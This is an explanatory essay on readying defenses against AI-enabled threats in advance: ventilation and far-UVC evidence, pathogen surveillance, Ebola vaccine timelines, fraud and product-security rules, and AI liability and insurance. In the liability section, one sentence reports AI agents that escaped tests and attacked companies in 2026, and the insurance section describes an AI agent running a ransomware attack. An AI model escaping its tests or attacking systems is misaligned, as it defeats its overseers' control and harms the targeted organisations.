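Suppose a classroom holds 200 cubic meters of air and its ventilation replaces that volume twice an hour. Two portable filters that each clean 400 cubic meters an hour add the equivalent of four more air changes. With six changes instead of two, the concentration of infectious particles settles at roughly a third of its former level. The benefit is smaller for someone sitting next to the infected person.

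Conventional germicidal lamps can injure skin and eyes, so installers have to shield them or aim them above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, barely penetrates the outer layers of the skin and eyes because its wavelength is shorter, so far-UVC lamps can treat the air people are breathing.

The best real-world evidence is for germicidal ultraviolet light in general, and it comes from a randomized trial in Australian aged care homes. Shoubridge and Rogers (2026) describe the trial, which they helped to run, in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*. The researchers put ultraviolet appliances in communal areas and compared the same homes with and without them over two years.

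In a study of germicidal UV light in aged care, the main comparison found a decrease in infections that could have been due to chance, while a separate analysis of weekly cases found a statistically significant drop of 12.2 percent, according to CMM's *Study Reports Mixed Results on Germicidal UV Light Effectiveness*. The researchers estimated that the light prevented about 9 percent of infections, or 92 a year per 1,000 residents, according to The Medical Republic's *UV light tech cuts respiratory infections in aged care*. That fell short of a 20 percent benchmark.

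A reduction of about a tenth is plausible, since residents could still catch infections in their bedrooms, but one trial with a mixed result doesn't establish it. An outside expert told Facilities Dive that he knew of no earlier randomized trial of air cleaning in nursing homes. It is also unclear whether the appliances are worth their cost. In Flinders University's *Spotlight on technology to protect older Australians from respiratory infections* (2025), the lead researcher called them cost-effective, but in a statement in Facilities Dive, the researchers said only that the appliances could be useful "if shown to be cost-effective".

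*Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, a trial that ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists as completed, compared far-UVC lamps with placebo lights in long-term care. Its results would be better evidence on far-UVC than the Australian ones. Health agencies hesitate to recommend the lamps without more data, so few people buy them, prices stay high, and researchers have few installations to study.

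### How large a cut in transmission is enough?

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If a protection prevents a given share of those infections, then:

*new R = old R × (1 − share prevented)*

An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Protections must therefore prevent more than 1 − 1/R of transmissions, where R is the average number of people each infected person would infect without them. That threshold is 23 percent for a disease with an R of 1.3, 50 percent for an R of 2, and 83 percent for an R of 6.

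Suppose R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is 2, and 60 percent of infections happen in public buildings. Air cleaning that halves the infections there prevents 30 percent of the total and lowers R to 1.4, so the outbreak still grows. If respirators then prevent 40 percent of the remaining infections, R falls to 0.84 and the outbreak shrinks.

Lowering R is useful while people wait for a vaccine, even if R stays above one. The table starts with one case and assumes that each round of infection takes five days, so there are 20 rounds in 100 days.

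| Infections prevented | R | New infections in the 20th round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | About 1,050,000 |
| 12% | 1.76 | About 81,000 |
| 30% | 1.4 | About 840 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 58% | 0.84 | Almost none |

Real outbreaks would not follow these figures exactly, because people become immune or change their behavior. The 12 percent row also isn't a prediction for ultraviolet lamps, because the Australian trial measured infections in homes where visitors and staff could bring in new ones, not R across a population. But the table is a partial answer to the objection that these measures have uncertain effects. Even if air cleaning prevents far fewer infections than its supporters hope, it could greatly reduce the number of people infected before a vaccine arrives, provided it covers most of the places where people infect each other.

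### Sequencing everything in a sample

Most tests detect a genetic sequence that their makers already know. In May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus. *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, 2026) reports that the most common frontline test detected the better-known Zaire virus but not Bundibugyo, which substantially delayed the confirmation and isolation of cases.

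With metagenomic sequencing, analysts don't have to guess the pathogen in advance. A machine reads fragments of all the genetic material in a patient's sample or in wastewater, and software compares them with known organisms. Analysts can then look for fragments that resemble a dangerous family of viruses, or for any unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common every week.

A new virus is hard to detect in wastewater because almost all of the material there comes from harmless sources. Suppose one fragment in 10 million comes from the virus. A laboratory that reads 100 million fragments will find about ten of them. To find ten when a tenth as many people are infected, it would have to read a billion, so earlier detection requires much more sequencing. The benefit could still be large. If each infected person infects two others on average, and infections are five days apart, a response that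 starts ten days earlier starts when each round of infections is a quarter of the size.

There is good evidence that wastewater can give early warning of a known virus. IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) cites a finding by the analytics company Airfinity that the concentration of the COVID-19 virus in wastewater closely tracked hospital admissions. Finding an unknown virus is harder, because nobody knows which genetic sequence to look for. IPPS also reports that poorer countries lack capacity for genomic surveillance, that data systems are fragmented, and that detection is poorly linked to vaccine and drug development.

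### What can be ready before a vaccine

The 100 Days Mission, launched in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for large-scale use within 100 days of a pandemic threat being identified. Vaccine developers can do much of the supporting work in advance, although they cannot design the final vaccine until the pathogen is known.

| Part of the response | Ready beforehand | Must wait for the pathogen |
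|---|---|---|
| Design | Vaccine platform, prototypes for related viruses | The sequence that the vaccine will target |
| Manufacturing | Factories, trained staff, raw materials | Doses of the new vaccine |
| Trials | Protocols, equipped sites, trained staff | Evidence that the vaccine protects people |
| Approval | Review procedures, data on the platform | Safety and efficacy data for the vaccine |
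| Money | Contracts, emergency funds | The decision on which vaccines to buy |

A vaccine platform is a standard method that developers adapt to each new pathogen. The University of Oxford's ChAdOx1 platform, for example, uses a harmless virus to carry a gene from the pathogen into the body. Oxford used it for a COVID-19 vaccine and then for one against Bundibugyo virus. No platform suits every pathogen, so IPPS recommends investing in several.

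The Bundibugyo outbreak tested these preparations. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, describe the work of their employer, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Within three days of the international emergency declaration on May 17, CEPI activated six existing networks of laboratories, manufacturers and other specialists. Within two weeks it had funded three vaccines. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of the Oxford vaccine's active ingredient for the first trials, and volunteers received the first trial doses 80 days after Congo reported its first case. Reaching that stage took more than twice as long in the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, even though work on a vaccine had already begun.

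But there was no approved Bundibugyo vaccine on August 25, day 100. The first vaccine designed for the virus entered efficacy testing on November 30, day 197, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). The trial had started in October with Ervebo, a vaccine for Zaire ebolavirus that may offer some protection against Bundibugyo. Its organizers had designed it to test several vaccines, so they did not need a separate trial for the new one. They give the vaccines to contacts of confirmed patients, so they could not run the trial before an outbreak.

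*Ebola at 100 Days* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Congo had more than 5,500 confirmed Ebola cases by day 100. By November 29 it had 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). Even a perfect vaccine on day 100 would have come too late for about 45 percent of the people infected by November 29.

Existing drugs can sometimes be used sooner than vaccines. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reports that researchers are testing whether the experimental antiviral pill obeldesivir prevents disease in people recently exposed to the virus. A stock of drugs that work against whole families of viruses would make early drug use possible more often, but IPPS considers the supply of new treatments thin.

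In January, months before the outbreak, IPPS judged that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding for priority diseases other than COVID-19 had fallen 29 percent in the 2024 financial year, and Ebola funding had fallen 37 percent. Only three vaccine candidates had moved to a later stage of trials since the previous assessment. Funding for platforms had risen 21 percent, but in August 2025 the US government canceled 22 projects on mRNA, the technology behind some COVID-19 vaccines.

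Some preparation has continued. In June, CEPI and the vaccine alliance Gavi started a scheme that includes up to $40 million to help manufacturers build production capacity before anyone knows whether a Bundibugyo vaccine works, according to Swissinfo's *Ebola vaccine*. If the vaccines fail, much of that money is lost, but waiting for trial results would delay the first large deliveries. In October, CEPI announced up to $8.2 million for a network of African trial sites that keep trained staff and equipment ready between outbreaks, according to its *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* (2026).

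### Does biology favor the attacker?

Some people doubt that any amount of preparation would be enough. A pathogen copies itself without further work by the attacker, while defenders have to protect millions of people. An attacker can also choose a pathogen for which no vaccine exists, and AI design tools may give attackers more such pathogens to choose from.

This is a strong argument against relying on vaccines. Bundibugyo is a natural virus with well-studied relatives, yet its first dedicated vaccine took more than six months to reach efficacy testing. The argument is weaker against physical barriers. An attacker might alter a virus's surface so that antibodies no longer bind to it, but that would not help it get through a filter, which catches particles by their size and movement. Supporters of defensive accelerationism, Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up technologies that help defense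 more than attack, favor air cleaning partly for this reason.

Attackers could respond by choosing a more contagious pathogen. If R were 6, the air cleaning and respirators in the earlier example would lower it only to about 2.5, so the outbreak would keep growing. Respirators could still keep enough nurses, power plant operators and water engineers healthy to maintain essential services, which is a more realistic aim for a stockpile than stopping the outbreak.

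An attacker could also choose a pathogen that doesn't spread through the air. Health workers can sometimes contain such diseases without a vaccine by finding and isolating patients and monitoring their contacts. The Bundibugyo outbreak had also spread to Uganda, which was free of Ebola again by about day 100, according to IPPS. In eastern Congo, where violence has made this work dangerous, people nobody was monitoring were still falling ill in December.

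## Which institutional rules can be changed in advance?

Some rules work as air filters do, even if nobody recognizes the threat. If a company's staff follow a rule against making payments based only on a phone call, a caller who perfectly imitates the chief executive's voice still won't get any money.

Under this rule, a signal that AI can forge no longer has authority. Other rules add a delay or require a second person's approval, so that a deceived employee cannot complete a harmful step alone. A rule can also give a duty to someone who is able to act but has had little reason to. For example, a law can require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Liability law does this more generally by making people pay for harm they could have prevented.

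### Payment procedures

Under a call-back rule, an employee who gets an unusual payment request ends the conversation and calls the person on a number the company already had. The attacker then has to take over that phone line or alter the company's records beforehand, and a better voice clone helps much less with either. The British consumer group Which? gives individuals similar advice. The rule fails if the employee uses a number from the request itself, or if the chief executive can waive it, because an attacker impersonating the chief executive can then waive it too.

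Lloyds Bank (2026) warns that scam messages rush people or tell them to keep things secret. A one-day hold on a large payment to a new account works against this pressure by giving the customer time to talk to someone, though it also delays genuine payments.

A second approver helps only if they check the request independently. Suppose a good fake fools each employee 20 percent of the time. If two employees check separately, it fools both 4 percent of the time. If both join the same fake video call, it could fool both close to 20 percent of the time, so the second employee should be the one who calls the requester back.

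British figures suggest that people can resist impersonation even as the imitations improve. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, covers authorized push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into making the payment. Losses to criminals posing as a company's chief executive fell 53 percent in 2025, to £5.6 million. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell 18 percent, to £55.5 million, and the number of cases was about a fifth of its 2021 level. UK Finance credits public campaigns and banks' warnings during payments. It did not measure how many companies use call-backs, so these figures do not show how much that rule contributed.

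Losses to investment scams rose 40 percent in the same year, to £221.5 million, and losses to all authorized payment fraud rose 19 percent, to £576.4 million. A call-back does little to protect someone who believes in a fake investment, because they would be calling the fraudster.

### Making banks pay for fraud

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers, very small businesses and charities that fall for these scams. The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim for payments between UK accounts, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. The receiving firm holds the fraudster's account and can notice money arriving from strangers and leaving within minutes, but before the rule it had little financial reason to look.

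The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which wrote the rule, paid for a study of the rule's first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that scam losses over Britain's main instant-payment system were about 21 percent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms reimbursed rose from 54 to 65 percent. One firm that had not joined the earlier voluntary scheme made several changes, including holding risky payments before releasing them, and lost about half as much as it had forecast.

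The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group and could not isolate the rule's effect. The best evidence of an effect is that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23 percent at most. But firms with unusually high fraud rates often improve anyway, so some of this difference would probably have appeared without the rule.

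Some of the fraud may also have moved to payments to foreign accounts, which the rule does not cover. Consumers' losses on these payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, the net reduction would be only £34 million a year, less than the £44 million to £56 million that firms spend on extra prevention and administration. That assumption is pessimistic. Fraud might have grown without the rule, in which case the rule prevented more than £73 million in losses.

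UK Finance's total rose in 2025 partly because it counts a scam when a firm closes the claim. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them, so many of those payments predate the rule. This delay is becoming a less convincing explanation. Losses rose another 22 percent in the first half of 2026, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026). Cases of advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a deposit for something that never arrives, more than doubled, and most of those victims probably notice the fraud fairly soon.

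Payment Expert (2026) reports a fraud-technology company's objection that the rule may only shift losses from victims to banks. But in the rule's first year the amount of fraud also fell, so firms reimbursed a larger share of it while paying out about as much in total as before.

Refunds could also make customers careless. The PSR (2026) has seen no sign of this, and firms rejected only 3 percent of claims for lack of care. But firms told Frontier Economics that they find it hard to reject claims for that reason. In early 2025 only 24 percent of consumers knew about the rule, so most had no reason to behave differently.

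Banks complain that they are the only companies required to reimburse victims, although two-thirds of cases begin online. Their trade association, UK Finance, wants technology and telecom companies to contribute. This would benefit its members, but the argument is sound because a social media company can remove a fake advertisement before anyone sees it. When UK Finance shared fraud intelligence with one large platform in a trial, the platform detected 30 percent more fraudulent advertisements.

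### A product-security law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties on companies that make connected products, from routers to business software. These companies control the code, so they can fix a flaw for all their customers at once. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). It must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 (itcko, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Companies had previously shared such information mostly by choice (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026).

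The reporting duty covers only severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already using, so it will not add thousands of AI-found bugs to anyone's backlog. It also does not require anyone to search for flaws. Its main benefit is that response teams in other countries can warn users sooner. But details of an unpatched flaw would also be useful to attackers. According to the European Commission, a national team may delay passing on these details for security reasons in exceptional cases.

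The main duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test them regularly, list their software components and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. These duties will become more demanding as AI improves, even if legislators don't amend the law, because any vulnerability that a new model finds becomes a known one.

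The law will still not cover many devices, because its main duties don't apply to products sold before December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. If open-weight models trailed by the usual lag, they would match Mythos Preview by November 2026, 13 months before those duties begin.

### Human approval for high-stakes decisions

Organizations can also limit what their own AI systems may do. A power company might let an AI system balance the grid but require an engineer's approval before it cuts power to a district. An attacker who tricks the system into trying to cut the power would still need the engineer's approval. The company can write this rule before it buys the system, and the rule applies whether an attack or a fault causes the attempt.

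Requiring an engineer's approval adds little protection if the engineer cannot judge the request. An engineer who gets 400 requests in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each and will probably start approving them out of habit. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital tool that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so an alert could partly reflect the doctor's own decision.

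A person who approves an AI system's actions needs information from outside that system, such as a reading from a separate meter, and permission to refuse. Companies can leave enough time for these checks by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. Approval can be too slow in an emergency, so a company whose network is under attack could let its AI disconnect an infected computer immediately and require approval only to reconnect it.

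The EU's AI Act has rules of this kind for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. People must be able to oversee and override these systems. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match from a remote facial-recognition system before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them.

### Rules that wait for a measured capability

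A standing rule suits a call-back, which takes a few minutes, but a one-day hold on every large transfer might be too disruptive to keep in force for years before anyone needs it. A government could write the rule for the hold now and have it take effect when tests show that AI has reached a stated level of capability.

Stock exchanges already have rules that take effect when a measurement crosses a threshold. US exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. Everyone can see the index, and the exchanges have the authority to stop trading and have planned the halt in advance. A rule triggered by an AI capability also needs a reliable test, someone authorized to act on the result, and a prepared response.

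The test is probably the hardest to provide. Suppose a regulator wants the one-day hold to begin when cloned voices fool most bank customers. Testers would have to try the latest voice generators on a realistic sample of customers and repeat the test as new ones appear. Tests can go out of date quickly, as AISI's Zero Energy network did, and a model can become more dangerous after a test if someone gives it better software. The regulator should therefore set the threshold somewhat below the level it fears and accept that the hold may sometimes start too early.

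Someone then has to declare that a model has reached the threshold. A developer would have a commercial reason not to declare this about its own product. An independent institute would be a better choice, but it would need access to models before release and the legal power to start the rule without a new vote. It would also need a way to end the rule if the test proves wrong or banks find a less disruptive defense.

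Banks would have to build the hold into their software, agree on exemptions and rehearse it beforehand. If the rule takes effect when the first closed model reaches the threshold, banks would usually have four to seven months before an open-weight model reaches it too. That is plenty of time to switch on a prepared hold, but too little to write a law from scratch.

### Why rules that need no AI still arrive late

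A finance director can introduce call-backs within a week. Laws take much longer, even when writing and following them doesn't require a new AI model. The table shows how long several rules took to apply after authorities had finalized them.

| Rule | Final or in force | Applies from | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK fraud reimbursement | December 2023 | October 2024 | 10 months |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | December 2024 | September 2026 | 21 months |
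| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | December 2024 | December 2027 | 36 months |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | August 2024 | December 2027, originally August 2026 | 40 months |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2024 | August 2028, originally August 2027 | 48 months |

Negotiations add to these waits. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, more than five years before its main duties begin. Manufacturers need some of that time to change their products, but many do not use it. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66 percent of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act.

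The EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties through an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of them would have applied, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Companies that had prepared for the original date spent money earlier than they had to, which gives them a reason to wait next time.

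A rule's drawbacks are visible before its benefits. When banks hold payments to check for fraud, a customer whose house deposit arrives a day late will complain, but nobody can identify the customers whom the hold saved from fraud. The firms that bear a rule's costs are better organized than future victims. The Payment Systems Regulator had planned to make firms reimburse up to £415,000 per claim, but after firms objected, it reduced the limit to £85,000 shortly before the rule took effect. The reduction probably cost victims little, since the lower limit still covers more than 95 percent of reimbursable losses.

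Weak evidence makes it easier to argue for delay, and Bengio and colleagues found that resilience measures are uneven and largely untested. Governments could learn more by starting a rule at some firms a few months before others. If the PSR had done this, Frontier Economics could have compared the two groups. Criminals might have moved to the firms that started later, making the rule look more effective than it was, but investigators could have tracked that movement and learned how easily fraud shifts.

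## Can liability and insurance be settled before the harm?

British banks know in advance what a successful scam will cost them, which gives them a reason to stop it. Liability law creates the same incentive for harm in general by requiring whoever is legally responsible to pay. Liability is a remedy because the payment compensates the victim. It is also an avoidance measure, like criminal punishment, because the threat of having to pay deters carelessness.

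Deterrence works only if people know the rules before they act. A software company that learns in 2028 that it is liable for a product it sold in 2026 cannot go back and test the product better before selling it. Legislators don't need access to an AI model to write liability rules, so they can write them before a dangerous capability appears.

### Who would pay for an AI-enabled attack?

Suppose a criminal rents access to an open-weight model from a hosting company. The model finds a flaw in the software that stores a hospital's patient records, and the criminal uses it to lock the records and demand a ransom. Without the records, a doctor gives a patient the wrong drug. The patient could try to sue any of five parties.

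| Possible defendant | Why they might owe money | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal | Attacked the hospital deliberately | Police may never find them |
| The model's developer | Released a model that could find such flaws | Someone else committed the crime |
| The hosting company | Ran the model without watching for misuse | The requests may have looked like ordinary security work |
| The software's maker | Sold a product with the flaw | A careful company can miss a flaw |
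| The hospital | Did not install a patch or keep usable backups | It may have been as careful as other hospitals |

A victim who sues the developer of an AI model used in a crime normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's conduct. The developer can reply that the criminal would have used another model. This reply becomes more convincing as similar models spread, so the first company to release a capability faces the most legal risk.

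Courts also hesitate to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime, unless the defendant should have foreseen it and had a duty to guard against it. Developers now test their models' hacking abilities before release, so they will struggle to claim that they could not have foreseen the models being misused for hacking. But if courts used those tests as evidence only against the companies that ran them, other developers might prefer not to test.

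Open-weight developers cannot watch for misuse or withdraw a model after an attack. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) proposed making developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes that result from the spread of their weights, whether they released the weights or had them stolen. Developers would have to insure against this liability or face severe criminal penalties. Insurers would charge nothing extra for a model with no feasible path to catastrophe, which would give developers a reason to pay for thorough outside evaluations. But several of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American or European court might struggle to collect damages from them.

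Some defendants could not pay the damages they owed, and lawyers call them "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether the leading AI companies could pay about $20 billion, an amount that insurers could plausibly cover. The largest developers have the money for many claims, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. But a major disaster could exhaust their reserves, and a start-up would run out of money much sooner.

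### Charging for a catastrophe that has not happened

Compensation is a weak deterrent when the possible damages exceed what the company could pay. In Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The claims would bankrupt its developer, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the system might kill two million instead.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting the missing money earlier through punitive damages, which courts normally add to compensation to punish reckless or malicious conduct. Weil would add them when a smaller accident, one the developer can pay for, shows that the developer was also risking a catastrophe.

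As an invented example, suppose a developer's system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million of it. Suppose the system also has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a related accident that does $50 million of damage. For the developer to expect to pay the other $90 million a year, a court would have to award $9 billion in punitive damages for each of these smaller accidents.

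That award would be 180 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) says that Weil's proposal may violate the constitutional right to due process and would require a major change in doctrine throughout tort law, the law of civil wrongs. It also argues that the damages might not send developers a clear signal. If the jury in the example thought the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000, the award would rise to $90 billion.

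Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. Weil accepts this objection in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and replies that the damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked, so that developers gain most from precautions that reduce both. This is sensible, but the jury would also have to estimate how closely they are linked.

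Some catastrophes may happen without a smaller accident first, and Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for these. His proposal therefore seems better suited to hacking, where small break-ins are common, than to engineered pandemics. Even an incident that gives clear warning may not lead to a lawsuit. The AI agents that escaped tests and attacked companies in 2026 caused no reported damage, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, so their targets may have little to claim.

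Three other researchers have argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. By February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), he was combining punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. The required insurance would be larger for models with more dangerous capabilities. Legislators could adopt strict liability and the insurance requirement without deciding how to calculate punitive damages.

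### What the law already decides

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent. It counts software as a product, and its recitals list AI systems as an example of software, regardless of how they are supplied.

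Several of its rules deal with the obstacles in the hospital example. A hacker's involvement does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes. A court can order the maker to hand over evidence, and if the maker fails to do so, the court must presume the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The product-security duties that begin in December 2027 should therefore help victims in court. A maker that can still update its software remains liable if it fails to supply the updates needed for safety.

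Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defense. AI vulnerability finders will probably make the defense harder to prove. Before 2026, a company could plausibly have argued that a flaw experts had missed for decades was undiscoverable. That argument is much weaker once a commercially available model can find the flaw, because the defense also depends on what became discoverable while the maker still controlled the product.

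But the hospital could not claim under the directive, which allows only individuals to claim for their own losses, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. The patient could claim for the injury, while the hospital would have to rely on its contract with the software's maker, other national laws or its insurance.

It is unclear whether open-weight developers would be liable under the directive. It exempts free and open-source software only if the software is developed or supplied outside any commercial activity, so a company that gives away weights to promote its business may not qualify. A victim would still have to show that the model was defective. If someone had removed the model's refusals, the developer could argue that the defect arose after the model left its control. Whoever substantially modified the model and released it again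 would count as its manufacturer, but that person may be anonymous and have no money.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault and causation easier to prove in claims outside product liability. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so victims who have to prove negligence still depend on each country's rules.

In the United States, most of these questions fall under state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was responsible, so the law helps plaintiffs more when a company's own agent causes harm than when a criminal misuses a model. Court decisions offer little guidance so far. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers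 Are Silent On AI Losses*, RAND researchers found that 60 percent of the 249 generative AI lawsuits in a database they examined concerned intellectual property or improper training.

### How insurers set a price

If 2 in 100 hospitals suffer an attack each year and each attack costs $5 million, claims average $100,000 per hospital per year. An insurer charges that amount plus its expenses and a return for the investors whose money would pay for an unusually bad year.

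Insurers usually use past claims to estimate how often attacks happen and how much they cost, but they have few claims from attacks run by AI. Databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, which found that reported incidents and lawsuits were growing by 29.7 to 62.2 percent a year, depending on the database. Eling warns that the growth partly reflects better reporting and wider use of AI. The databases also mostly cover harms other than AI-run attacks. In the one RAND examined, 84 percent of generative AI incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes.

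The Actuary's *Insights* adds that insurers cannot see how companies build and manage their AI tools. Companies with riskier systems are more likely to buy insurance, and an insured company may become less careful. Insurers try to limit both problems by questioning applicants. Some cyber insurance applications have more than fifty items on precautions such as backups, login security and prompt patching, according to Help Net Security's *Reading between the lines of a cyber insurance policy* (2026). Most of these precautions need no AI, so insurers can encourage them years before a new capability spreads. An insurer may refuse to pay a customer that answered falsely. Insurers deny 40 to 44 percent of cyber claims, according to independent analyses.

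Missing data is a bigger problem for insurers when many customers could have losses at once, and AI makes that more likely. If losses came one at a time, an insurer could start with a high price and correct it after a few years. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, describe an attack that the security company Sysdig reported in July 2026 as the first ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent. The agent got in through a flaw that already had a patch and through login details nobody had changed. Many companies have the same weaknesses, so an attacker could cheaply repeat the attack against thousands of them at once.

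### The same losses, together or apart

Two hypothetical insurers each have 1,000 customers, and every customer has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a given year, so each insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. The first insurer's customers have independent losses, but the second's all use the same AI provider, whose failure would cause all 1,000 losses at once.

European rules require insurers to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. In the table, investors want 8 percent a year for the capital they put at risk, and the prices exclude insurers' expenses.

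| | Independent losses | Correlated losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims the insurer must be able to pay | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $9 million | $990 million |
| Yearly return to investors | $0.72 million | $79.2 million |
| Price per customer | $10,720 | $89,200 |

The second insurer needs 110 times as much capital and must charge each customer about eight times as much, although a customer's chance of a loss is the same. Many customers would refuse to pay $89,200 to insure against an average loss of $10,000.

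Past claims would also be a poor guide for the second insurer. It has a 90 percent chance of paying nothing in its first ten years, and it might cut prices as a result. Years of good results are therefore weak evidence that an insurer could survive a correlated attack.

Real losses fall between these extremes. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that an Aon executive said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports that the reinsurer considers extreme cyber losses of this kind too large for private insurers. Cyber insurers worldwide collected nearly $15 billion in premiums in 2025, while Lloyd's of London has estimated that a major attack on payment systems could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion.

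### Exclusions, silence and new policies

Most insurance policies do not mention AI. Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risks that insurers cover fall under these "silent" policies. A customer may well get paid under one, but may have to go to court first. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for damage from the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, and its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. An appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. By the time of the ruling, Lloyd's required standalone cyber policies to state that they exclude state-backed attacks, which insurers could have done before NotPetya.

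Some insurers are now excluding AI-related harm from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording appears in most American property and liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage caused by generative AI. By midyear, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. State regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

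It is less clear how many customers have lost coverage. Artzt and deVadoss write that most large insurers have adopted the standard exclusion or a broader one. But RAND had no figures on adoption, and Bloomberg Law says the rollout has been limited so far. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically, so an approved exclusion may not be in anyone's policy yet.

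By contrast, Reuters found in August that cyber insurers were generally clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. QBE's head of cyber called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". A hospital attacked by an AI agent would therefore probably still have coverage, but it may be limited. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a company with $5 million of coverage might have only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some insurers also exclude failures that hit many customers at once.

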